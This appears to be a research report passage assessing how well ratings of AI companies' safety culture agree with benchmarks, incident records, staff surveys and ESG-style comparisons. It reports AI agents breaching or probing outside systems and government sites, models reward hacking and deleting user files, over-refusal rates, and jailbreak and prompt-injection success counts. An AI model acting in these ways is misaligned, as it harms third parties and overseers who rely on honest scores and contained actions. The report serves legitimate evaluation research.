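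A low correlation between the two culture measures would be hard to interpret because the raters define the trait differently. SaferAI's coders score commitments, while the Index's indicator measures whether staff feel able to raise concerns, using evidence that includes leaders' behaviour, third-party reports and past incidents. The panel found that some companies, including OpenAI and Meta, had worse records than their policies suggest. If so, a document coder and a well-informed reviewer should disagree about these companies, and a high correlation would suggest that the reviewer had also relied on the documents.

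## Tests of model behaviour and incident records

Panel members and document coders depend on what companies publish, but anyone with access to a secretive company's model can give it the same hostile prompts as an open company's model and count how many succeed. Model tests therefore differ most from the other existing methods, and shared documents would not easily explain any agreement between them and the panel. Incident records have some of the same advantage. Model tests are not fully separate from the panel's ratings, however, because benchmark results are used in the Index's current harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score.

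A model's behaviour is at best indirect evidence of the culture of the company that built it. Managers decide how long engineers may spend on a fault before launch, engineers choose the training methods, training shapes the model's habits, and testers see only a sample of them. Computing power and model size also affect the result. A company may release a well-behaved model because its staff care about safety, or because somebody copied a published technique. A bad result is perhaps better evidence than a good one, at least when the company left out a cheap, well-known fix.

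### How far 56 benchmarks agree

For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, researchers from several American universities and Microsoft ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. They labelled the benchmarks by aim, putting 17 under four capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 under seven safety labels, such as refusal, privacy and bias. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the model scores on every pair of benchmarks, and compared pairs that shared a label with pairs that did not.

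The main analysis left out eight benchmarks. Four were too easy to separate the best models from the middling ones. The other four ranked models differently from an earlier Stanford study, mostly because of the format of the answers. In one of these, models were instructed to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. On the ten retained benchmarks that Stanford had also run, the two sets of rankings correlated at 0.74 on average, though only three models appeared in both studies.

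The table gives the main results for the remaining 48 benchmarks, including separate figures for older and newer models.

| Comparison | All 53 models | Released before October 2024 | Released from October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation within capability labels, minus average within safety labels | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Average correlation within capability labels, minus average between them | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
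| Correlation between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| Bias scores: same benchmark and different group, minus different benchmark and same group | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Safety benchmarks agree with each other far less than capability benchmarks do, and the gap was wider among newer models. For refusal, safety detection and bias, correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often close to zero or negative. In an analysis of individual questions, treating two safety benchmarks with the same label as measures of separate abilities predicted a model's answers noticeably better than assuming a single ability, while for two capability benchmarks with the same label both approaches did about equally well.

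The capability benchmarks have the opposite weakness, in that they agree with one another but do not distinguish reasoning from knowledge. A reasoning benchmark agrees with a knowledge benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark. Some safety benchmarks seem to measure general ability too. Those labelled ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark. The researchers did not adjust their correlations for general ability, so a company may look safer, or less safe, only because its models are more capable.

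Models that are good at refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. A test that counts only harmful requests therefore rewards general caution. Whether a good safety culture should produce a model with a high refusal score, or one that balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, is a matter of opinion, and the answer changes which companies rank first.

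The bias comparison is the closest the study comes to a proper multitrait-multimethod matrix, with race bias and gender bias as traits and the benchmarks as methods. In the notation used earlier, the 0.72 is S − V, which equals b(1 − f) − a(1 − r). Since a(1 − r) cannot be negative, b(1 − f) must be at least 0.72. Unless the benchmarks distort scores in opposite directions, at least 72 per cent of the variance in these bias scores comes from the benchmark rather than the kind of bias. This is the report's own calculation and assumes the same shares for every score.

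The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on how they score answers. In a regression predicting each pair's correlation from whether the benchmarks shared a label and whether they shared a scoring format, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When formats were divided only into those graded by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label coefficient fell to −0.058. Replacing the default AI judge with another on four benchmarks hardly changed any of the results.

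BBQ, a widely used bias test, may partly measure how well a model reasons. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ was also the only one of the study's bias benchmarks that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A document coder who gives a company credit for reporting a bias test may therefore be giving credit for a reasoning score.

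The study compares benchmarks rather than companies. Of its 53 models, eight came from Alibaba, two from Anthropic and one from xAI, and many were small. A matrix of AI companies still probably needs more than one column for "model safety", because two reasonable tests of it may rank the same models differently.

### Release dates and a second test of validity

Comparing companies through their models is also difficult because companies release models at different times. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard of 12 capability benchmarks. Among the 96 model configurations with a full set of scores, one general factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for release date lowered the share to 59.6 per cent, but the interval for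 the drop included zero. Zhu advises buyers to compare models from the same period.

He also asked whether four benchmarks of paid professional work measured anything distinct. They did not form a separate factor, so they failed the structural test that Campbell and Fiske's approach suggests. But when he held one of them back and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks, several factors explained 81 per cent of the variance, compared with 77 per cent for a simple average. This improvement disappeared with one family of statistical methods, so it is modest evidence.

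The panel's six separate domain grades for companies might likewise predict outcomes such as later incidents better than the overall score does, even if one general factor explained most of the variation in those grades. Nine companies are too few to show this, since even 96 configurations were few for Zhu's structural test.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 and developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with the chip company Nvidia. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it has interests in the industry it rates. Carnegie Mellon professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter founded the company in 2023, and it provides security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, according to a profile in one of Forbes' Balkan editions, *Vojska od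 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card".

These ties do not explain the results in any simple way, since xAI and Google DeepMind are also clients and their models did worst on one of the main tests. Nvidia's model did worst on another. OpenAI's first place deserves more caution because of Kolter's position. Clients also use Gray Swan's testers to find and repair weaknesses before release, so a company that buys a lot of this testing may do well on Gray Swan's benchmarks partly because it has practised on similar ones.

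The tracker measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task, in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that three more OpenAI models came next, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1 per cent. The two companies had the seven lowest rates. Open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest rates, but two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9 per cent, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had even higher ones. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is less than one scenario in 25, so their order means little. The difference between Anthropic and xAI is about 12 scenarios.

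The order was quite different for prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted it best, followed closely by Gemini 4 Carbon, against which attackers succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic's models were close. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attackers succeeded 64.7 per cent of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

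In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI tested safeguards against misuse by trying 1,500 combinations of publicly known attacks on each of four models. The tests covered cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, nuclear and similar dangers. FAR.AI counted "universal jailbreaks", attacks that unlock more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. The table shows the totals from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) beside the panel's scores and the tracker's reward-hacking rates.

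| Company | Panel score, July 2026 | Reward hacking (tracker) | Universal jailbreaks (FAR.AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5) | 0 (Claude Fable 5) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 249 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Higher than Anthropic's, lower than xAI's | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 448 (Grok 4.5) |

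The rank correlations with the panel were calculated for this report. For reward hacking, the order is OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, xAI, Google DeepMind. The squared rank differences sum to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.60, and 21 of the 120 possible orders would agree with the panel at least that well. For jailbreaks, the coefficient is 0.95, but it covers only four companies, with Anthropic and OpenAI tied. For prompt injection, no useful coefficient can be calculated, and Google's lead over Anthropic reverses the panel's order.

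Anthropic and OpenAI do well on tests that don't depend on their published policies, and xAI does badly. This supports the panel's ranking, at least at its two ends. Wealth does not easily explain the results, because Google is richer than Anthropic and OpenAI but its models did worse on two of the three tests.

### Different models from one company

Google's results are hard to explain with a single culture factor, which predicts that a company should do well or badly on all such tests. But Google's entry for reward hacking is Gemini 3.8 Flash, from a line of lighter, cheaper models, while its rivals' entries are flagships. If the entry were Gemini 4 Argon, from Google's leading tier, and Argon cheated less than the models from Z.ai and xAI, Google would be third and the correlation with the panel would rise from 0.60 to 0.90.

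Model age causes a similar problem in FAR.AI's test. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, while GPT-5.6 Sol was released to the public in July, so part of Google's poor result may be due to its older model. Age does not explain xAI's poor result, because xAI launched Grok 4.5 in the same week as GPT-5.6.

Models from the same company often behave differently in tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 looked better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often looked more worrying than either Claude model tested. Anthropic, which published the comparison, warned that the tests used simulated settings and that designing them involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom".

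Test results also depend on when the tests are run. In July 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR said that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had assessed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Less than five months later, an OpenAI model had the lowest reward-hacking rate on the tracker. OpenAI may have corrected the problem, or METR and Gray Swan may measure different things under similar names, as many of the 48 benchmarks did. The newsletter also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber capabilities within hours in pre-release testing. OpenAI says it fixed them before launch, and FAR.AI then found none, although its attacks were deliberately basic.

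Testing only one model per company limits how strongly the scores can correlate with any quality of the company, including its culture. If c is the share of the variance in test scores that lies between companies, and the rest lies between models of the same company, the correlation cannot exceed √c. With an invented value of c = 0.3, the limit is 0.55. Averaging the scores of four comparable models per company raises the between-company share of the variance to 4c / (1 + 3c) = 0.63 and the limit to 0.79. Results for one flagship per company could therefore correlate weakly with the panel's ratings even if the panel judged culture perfectly. A fair comparison would use several models from each company, matched by tier and release date.

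Differences between a company's model tiers are a nuisance, but they may also reflect its culture. A company that prevents cheating in its flagship model but allows it in a cheaper one has chosen which customers get careful work.

The kinds of safety being tested also differ in their commercial appeal. Businesses want models that resist hidden instructions, so even a company with no special concern for safety has a reason to prevent prompt injection. Strict safeguards against misuse are less attractive commercially because they can also block harmless requests. If a company's safety culture shows when safety conflicts with other goals, the jailbreak results are probably better evidence of it than the prompt injection results. Google did badly on jailbreaks, while Anthropic and OpenAI did well. However, the comparison covers only four models, and this explanation was devised after the results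 were known.

### What incident records count

In 2026 the panel's two highest-rated companies disclosed several cases in which their agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, broke into or probed outside systems. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) puts the number of agents that joined the attack at about 700.

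Anthropic's disclosures began at the end of July. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Reuters (September 2026) reported a fourth case in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI disclosed the same month that its agents had probed US government websites (Associated Press, September 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*).

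If the other seven companies in the Index have disclosed fewer cases, ranking by a simple count would put Anthropic and OpenAI at the bottom. That ranking would correlate negatively with the panel's scores, but it would not show that the panel is wrong. The number of disclosed incidents depends on how many risky tests or deployments a company runs, how often they go wrong, how many failures the company notices, and how many it makes public. A good safety culture should lower the failure rate and make the company more likely to notice and disclose failures, but it could raise or lower the number of tests.

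An invented example shows how the count can reverse the true order.

| Company | Tests run | Breaches per 100 tests | Breaches | Noticed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Careless | 1,000 | 3 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| Careless, tests little | 100 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The careful company discloses the most incidents, and one of the careless companies has a clean record. The real cases at Hugging Face and at the organisations Anthropic's models breached all arose from evaluations. A company that never tests its agents' hacking skills would not have run those evaluations, and it may also have no model capable of a serious breach. But a defender of the count could reply that repeated escapes from a sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain an evaluation, show poor control whatever the purpose of the test. Both points are fair, and the count alone is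 not enough to choose between them.

Disclosure does not always reflect openness either. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have kept silent for long. Anthropic's first disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, and the publicity may have prompted it. Anthropic's case also shows that a record can stay incomplete for a long time. At least some of the tests took place before the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but the panel could not have known about the breaches.

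In the Index, a serious incident can lower a company's grade under current harms, while an indicator under information sharing gives credit for reporting serious incidents and notifying governments. A company that discloses a breach could therefore lose points in one domain and gain them in the other. The institute also lists OpenAI's regular reports on malicious use of its systems among the company's achievements, although each report documents misuse.

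The records are also distorted by differences in the number of users, since companies with more users will attract more complaints and lawsuits, such as the wrongful-death claims against OpenAI and Google, even if their products are no more dangerous per user. When users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, an OpenAI employee answered that such cases were very rare, but nobody outside the company can check that without the number of sessions. Journalists also write more about famous companies, so a count based on press reports is partly affected by the same reputation that may influence the panel.

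Separating incidents by who found them would help, because those found by victims, courts or researchers are better evidence about control, while self-reported ones are better evidence about openness. If companies published the number of agent tests they run, researchers could convert incident counts into rates. Recording the time between a breach and its disclosure would also help, although a long delay may mean that the company was slow to notice the breach rather than that it hid anything.

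METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This resembles reward hacking, the behaviour on which OpenAI's newer models later did best in the tracker. The two results involve different models, so they do not contradict each other. But a benchmark of 25 scenarios may not predict what hundreds of agents do together over several days. Comparing each model's test scores with its later incidents would show how well the benchmark predicts them.

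## Surveys of companies, employees and researchers

Tests and incident records cover what a company's models do, but to learn how its staff treat safety when it conflicts with other goals, outsiders mostly have to ask. A company's policy team, its engineers and outside researchers know different things and have different reasons to slant their answers, so each group counts as a separate method in the matrix.

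### The questionnaire for companies

On 20 April, the Future of Life Institute emailed its 2026 questionnaire to the nine companies in the Index. It has 16 questions on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on internal use of new models, and nine on safety teams and frameworks. These add up to 34, though the institute counts 35. Most are multiple choice, with space for comments.

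The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists the companies that answered the July 2025 questionnaire, when Z.ai was still called Zhipu AI.

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud |
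| July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral |

In the last two editions, every company that answered the survey scored higher than every company that did not. If answering were unrelated to the score, the probability of this would be 1 in 56 for the eight companies in December 2025 and 1 in 126 for the nine in July 2026. (The calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.) But the gap between the two groups was small. Z.ai, the lowest scorer among those that answered, finished 0.02 points above Meta in December 2025 and 0.01 above Alibaba Cloud in July 2026. In July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind came first and third without answering.

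A company can do well without answering the questionnaire if it publishes a lot elsewhere, but not answering hurts it more if it has published little. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the entry for xAI is based on its answers to all 16 whistleblowing questions. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta, which had not answered, read "Fragments public" and cite their general codes of conduct. The entry for DeepSeek reads "No transparency". Reviewers have no reason to give a good grade when an entry is empty. The separate credit for answering the questionnaire is small.

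A company can also answer the questionnaire and still leave gaps. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Z.ai chose "Prefer not to answer" in December 2025 and "No changes since last year" in 2026. Both options skip the other whistleblowing questions, so reviewers learned nothing about Z.ai's whistleblowing policy from either questionnaire, although it counts as having answered both.

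### How far to believe the answers

The institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Some answers do not quite match the comments beside them. OpenAI chose the option that its policy gives "full" protection to staff who take concerns outside the company. The question mentioned regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, but OpenAI's comment refers only to government agencies. Google DeepMind chose the option that it had described all late changes to its latest model in the documentation, then explained that the summary for that model did not mention them. It called the changes very minor and pointed to a fuller report on the previous model. Neither company hid its qualification, but a coder who counted only the chosen options would have given both too much credit.

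Companies also differ in how they fill in a form. One question lists five elements of an emergency response, such as a tested way to withdraw a model within 12 hours and a live drill in the past year. Z.ai ticked all five. OpenAI and Anthropic ticked "Other" instead. OpenAI described its procedures and an occasion when it had used them, and Anthropic linked to its policies. Counting ticks would give Z.ai five points and OpenAI and Anthropic none, although Z.ai has no published safety framework. The institute's summary of the grades does credit Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". One grading sheet attributes emergency drills to Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, but this looks very much like Z.ai's answer entered under the wrong company.

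Self-assessments of safety frameworks can be compared with the panel's grades for them.

| Company | Company's own account of its framework | Panel's grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented | C |
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | B- |
| Meta | Substantially implemented | C- |
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress | C+ |
| Z.ai | No framework published | D- |

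The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.36, but it falls to −0.32 without Z.ai. The panel and the companies were judging somewhat different things, because a modest framework is easier to implement in full than an ambitious one. How strictly a company judges itself probably matters too. OpenAI may have made the least progress of the four, or it may have applied the strictest standard for calling a framework implemented.

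Some answers were against the company's interest. OpenAI reported that outside safety tests of its latest model finished only after broad use inside the company had begun, and that it had no written policy of notifying authorities when a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. The grading sheet on incident reporting quotes the second admission. For xAI, which did not answer, the same entry reads "No information found". Reviewers may well grade the two entries alike, in which case OpenAI gained nothing by disclosing that it had no such policy. The panel's recommendations to OpenAI include testing for internal risks before broad internal use.

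As a method in the matrix, the questionnaire adds less than its length suggests. The people who answer it probably work closely with those who write the company's policies, and many answers are links to those policies, so its distortions should correlate highly with those of document coding (a high f in the earlier notation). It is more useful for facts that appear nowhere else. In 2026, for example, the institute asked about the independence of outside testers, and OpenAI listed only the American and British government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to the company.

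### Trust among outside researchers

Researchers outside a company have less reason to flatter it, but most also know less about it. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw five organisations picked at random from a longer list of companies, governments and other bodies. They rated how much they would trust each one to shape advanced AI in the best interests of the public, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

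The researchers had relatively high trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. Facebook, now Meta, had the lowest rating of the American companies, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were rated significantly lower than every American company except Facebook. In a separate 2018 survey, the American public also distrusted Facebook more than any other American technology company. Researchers who had taken their first degree in China trusted both Chinese and Western companies more than those who had studied in the United States, and saw less difference between the two groups of companies.

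Only four companies can be compared between the 2019 survey and the 2026 Index, because Anthropic, xAI and Mistral did not exist in 2019. Researchers in 2019 trusted OpenAI and DeepMind more than Facebook and Alibaba, and the 2026 panel also rated those two higher. Two unrelated ratings would agree on the top two of four companies one time in six, so the match is only weak evidence that the ratings are related. It still raises a slight doubt about what the panel's ratings measure, because the 2019 respondents formed their views years before any of these companies had published a safety framework. The agreement could reflect either stable company cultures or stable reputations.

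A trust rating is a poor measure of safety culture because most respondents have never seen how a company settles an internal argument about a launch. They answer from news, papers, acquaintances and their opinion of the company's products. Some presumably worked for one of the companies, or hoped to.

Trust ratings could also help test for the halo effect described earlier, which depends on a company's general reputation. Nobody has measured that reputation directly for the companies in the Index. A current trust survey would do so, and partial correlation could then remove reputation from the agreement among the ratings. If, hypothetically, trust correlated at 0.80 with the Index and at 0.60 with SaferAI's scores, the 0.70 correlation between the Index and SaferAI would fall to (0.70 − 0.48) / √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.46, and reputation could account for much of the agreement.

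The correction can go too far, because some of the trust is earned, for example when former employees speak well of a company. It would help to ask respondents whether they had read the company's safety documents or knew anyone who worked there. The answers of those who said no to both would reflect almost only the company's reputation. If the panel's grades agreed with those answers as closely as with the answers of better-informed researchers, the evidence of a halo effect would be much stronger.

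### Employees, the missing column

Nobody appears to have published a survey that compares how staff at different AI companies see safety, speaking up or their leaders. The closest attempt is by AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey and says it will publish a report. But AIWI promises participants that it will not compare or rank companies, so that nobody can help or hurt an employer through their answers. This should make the answers more honest, but it also means the report will not include the company averages needed for the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

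*New Survey*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, did include company staff. The survey went to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They rated their agreement with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Respondents did not have to say what their own employers do, which is presumably one reason 33 of them agreed to be named.

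Companies may survey their own staff, but outsiders rarely see the results. Of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, only xAI's mentioned employee surveys, which helped it score 50 per cent for risk awareness. The survey it describes would ask staff to forecast capability gains and benchmark results, so it would reveal little about whether they feel able to object to a launch.

A staff survey would be the most informative addition to the matrix, mainly because employees see the decisions that safety culture is supposed to influence. SaferAI's coders and the panel disagreed about xAI, for example, but the engineers who would have to use the company's anonymous reporting channel know whether people trust it. Employees' answers would also depend much less on published documents than the existing ratings do, which would lower f.

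Staff may also distort their answers because they fear that a manager will identify them, or because they own shares and have a financial interest in their employer's reputation. People also judge their employer against their own expectations. Someone who joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety may be harder to satisfy than someone who joined another company for the salary, so the more careful company could get the lower average. This affects questions about satisfaction more than questions about events, such as whether a colleague's safety concern has delayed a release in the past year.

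### Staff surveys at nuclear plants

Nuclear power offers an easier test of whether such surveys measure anything beyond morale, because regulators and the industry keep detailed records on every plant. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a 2010 survey of staff at 63 sites, 97 per cent of the operating nuclear power plants in the United States. The survey's administrators invited 6,333 people, about 100 chosen at random from each site. Of these, 48 per cent responded, which left 2,876 usable answers, or 46 per site on average. Respondents rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers grouped the final 60 statements into nine factors, including management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and questioning attitude, and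 averaged the answers for each site.

They then correlated the averages with 11 measures of performance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates the plants, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The table shows eight, and the other three derive from the same inspection findings as the third row. A negative correlation means that sites with better survey scores tended to have fewer problems.

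| Measure | Source | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | Regulator | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Staff complaints to the regulator | Regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a cultural or organisational cause | Regulator | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Level of regulatory oversight | Regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | Industry | −0.27* | −0.45* |
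| Rate of human error | Industry | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | Industry | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff injuries | Industry | 0.01 | −0.25 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

The overall survey score correlated significantly with six of the 11 measures for 2010 and seven for 2011. Most of the correlations were modest, and the researchers estimate that culture accounts for 7 to 21 per cent of the variance in most measures. But with few exceptions the correlations were in the expected direction, and they link staff's questionnaire answers to events that respondents could not score, such as reactor shutdowns.

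The link may have other explanations. Staff answered in the summer of 2010, so a bad first half of the year at their plant may have led to more negative answers. This is less of a concern for the 2011 correlations, which average −0.27 across all 11 measures, against −0.26 for 2010. Persistent faults at a plant could still cause both negative answers and later trouble. A plant's reputation may also influence inspectors when they decide whether a fault has a cultural cause. But reputation cannot alter a chemistry reading, and the chemistry measure had the highest correlation in the table.

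Morrow and colleagues also cite reviews covering many industries, in which staff surveys of safety culture correlated at −0.22 to −0.39 with accidents and injuries, and at 0.43 to 0.61 with employees' own reports of how safely they behave. Some of the difference arises because behaviour is more closely related to culture than accidents are. The rest is probably method variance, since the same people answered the questions about culture and behaviour.

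### What the nuclear survey implies for AI companies

Staff surveys have the halo problem too. Eight of the nine factors correlated with one another at 0.79 on average across the sites, which is lower than the 0.92 among the panel's domains but high enough to suggest that employees also judge partly from a general impression of their workplace. Discriminant validity was also weak. Willingness to raise concerns should correlate most strongly with complaints to the regulator, since staff who trust the internal channels have less need of outside ones. In 2011 its correlation with complaints was −0.38, but its correlation with chemical impurities was −0.36 and with unplanned shutdowns −0.31. Questioning attitude did better, correlating with complaints at −0.41 and −0.48 in the two years.

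The ninth factor, personal responsibility, illustrates the risk of self-presentation. It was measured with statements about the respondent, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Nearly everyone agreed strongly, with an average of 6.54 out of 7, and the factor was unrelated to most of the performance measures. An AI survey should therefore ask people about their managers and colleagues. The company questionnaire has the same problem to a greater degree, because it asks each company about itself.

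The survey can also be used to estimate how the reliability of a site's average depends on the number of respondents. In the analysis of variance, the F statistic, which compares the variation between sites with the variation among colleagues, was 3.71 for the overall score, so the reliability of a site's average is (F − 1) / F = 2.71 / 3.71 = 0.73. With 46 respondents per site, the share of the variance in individual answers that lies between sites is (F − 1) / (F + 45) = 2.71 / 48.71, or about 6 per cent, and the rest lies among colleagues at the same site. If answers varied in the same way at AI companies, an average of ten employees per company would have a reliability of only (10 × 0.056) / (1 + 9 × 0.056) = 0.37. For willingness to raise concerns, the F statistic was 2.06, so even 46 respondents gave a reliability of about 0.51.

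AI companies may differ from one another more than plants that have the same regulator and much the same procedures, so fewer respondents may be enough. The small number of companies is a more serious limit. Morrow and colleagues mention an earlier study of offshore oil and gas installations in which the correlations between staff surveys and accident rates also ran in the expected direction, but none was significant because there were only 13 installations.

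An older, less encouraging result comes from *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a conference paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory. In a survey at a single plant, a specialised safety culture scale failed to distinguish groups of staff that should have differed. The groups may have shared one culture, or the scale may have measured a general attitude to the plant.

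## Agreement among company ratings in other industries

Researchers have compared rival ratings of the same organisations for decades, mostly in finance and health care, and their results give some idea of how much agreement to expect. The pairwise rank correlations among the Index, SaferAI's study, AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index averaged 0.75. Credit ratings agree much more closely than that, and social responsibility ratings agree much less closely.

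### Six ratings of 924 firms

Investors buy environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to learn how a firm treats nature, its workers and its shareholders. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the 924 firms that all six covered in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The average correlation was highest for environmental scores (0.53) and lowest for governance scores (0.30). Some firms in the top tenth of one agency's ratings were below average in another's.

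Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Berg and colleagues attribute the contrast with ESG ratings partly to the clearer definition of creditworthiness, which means the probability of default, while people disagree about what good ESG performance is. Financial reporting standards have also converged over a century, whereas ESG standards compete and many are voluntary, so firms decide much of what they report. Both explanations suggest that ratings of AI companies' safety would also agree poorly. Berg (2025), a short summary also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, expects the divergence to persist because ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) still describes the disagreement as prevalent.

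Rating agencies disagree even about plain facts. Membership in the UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative on corporate responsibility, is public, and agencies' scores for it correlated at 0.92. But their scores for whether a firm's chair and chief executive are different people correlated at only 0.59. On lobbying, two agencies' scores correlated negatively.

Disagreements also partly cancel when agencies add up their scores. Different agencies' water scores correlated at 0.36 on average and their energy scores at 0.38, compared with 0.53 for the environmental dimension as a whole. Two raters' overall scores for AI companies can likewise agree more closely than their scores on individual topics.

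### Scope, measurement and weight

In *Do ratings of firms converge*, Chatterji, Durand and colleagues (2016) found low agreement among social responsibility ratings, both because raters chose to measure different things and because they measured the same things inconsistently. The researchers had only a small part of the agencies' underlying data, so they could not determine how much each cause contributed.

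Berg and colleagues used all 709 indicators behind the six ratings to split the disagreement into three parts. Scope divergence arises when one agency counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying. Measurement divergence arises when both count the same thing but use different indicators, as when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Weight divergence arises when agencies give the same thing different importance in the overall rating.

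The calculation has four steps.

1. Sort the indicators into categories. The researchers created a category whenever at least two agencies had an indicator for the same attribute, and ended up with 64.
2. Average each agency's indicators within a category, which gives every firm a category score from that agency.
3. Estimate the agency's weights by regressing its overall rating on its own category scores. These regressions explained between 79 and 99 per cent of the variation in the ratings.
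4. Compare two agencies. Categories that only one of them covers give the scope part. Applying one common set of weights to the categories they share gives the measurement part, and the weight part is what remains.

On average, measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the divergence, scope for 38 per cent and weight for 6 per cent, so agreeing on weights would do little to reduce it. These shares varied widely between pairs of raters. For KLD and MSCI, which belong to the same provider and probably use similar data, scope accounted for 81 per cent and measurement for only 17 per cent.

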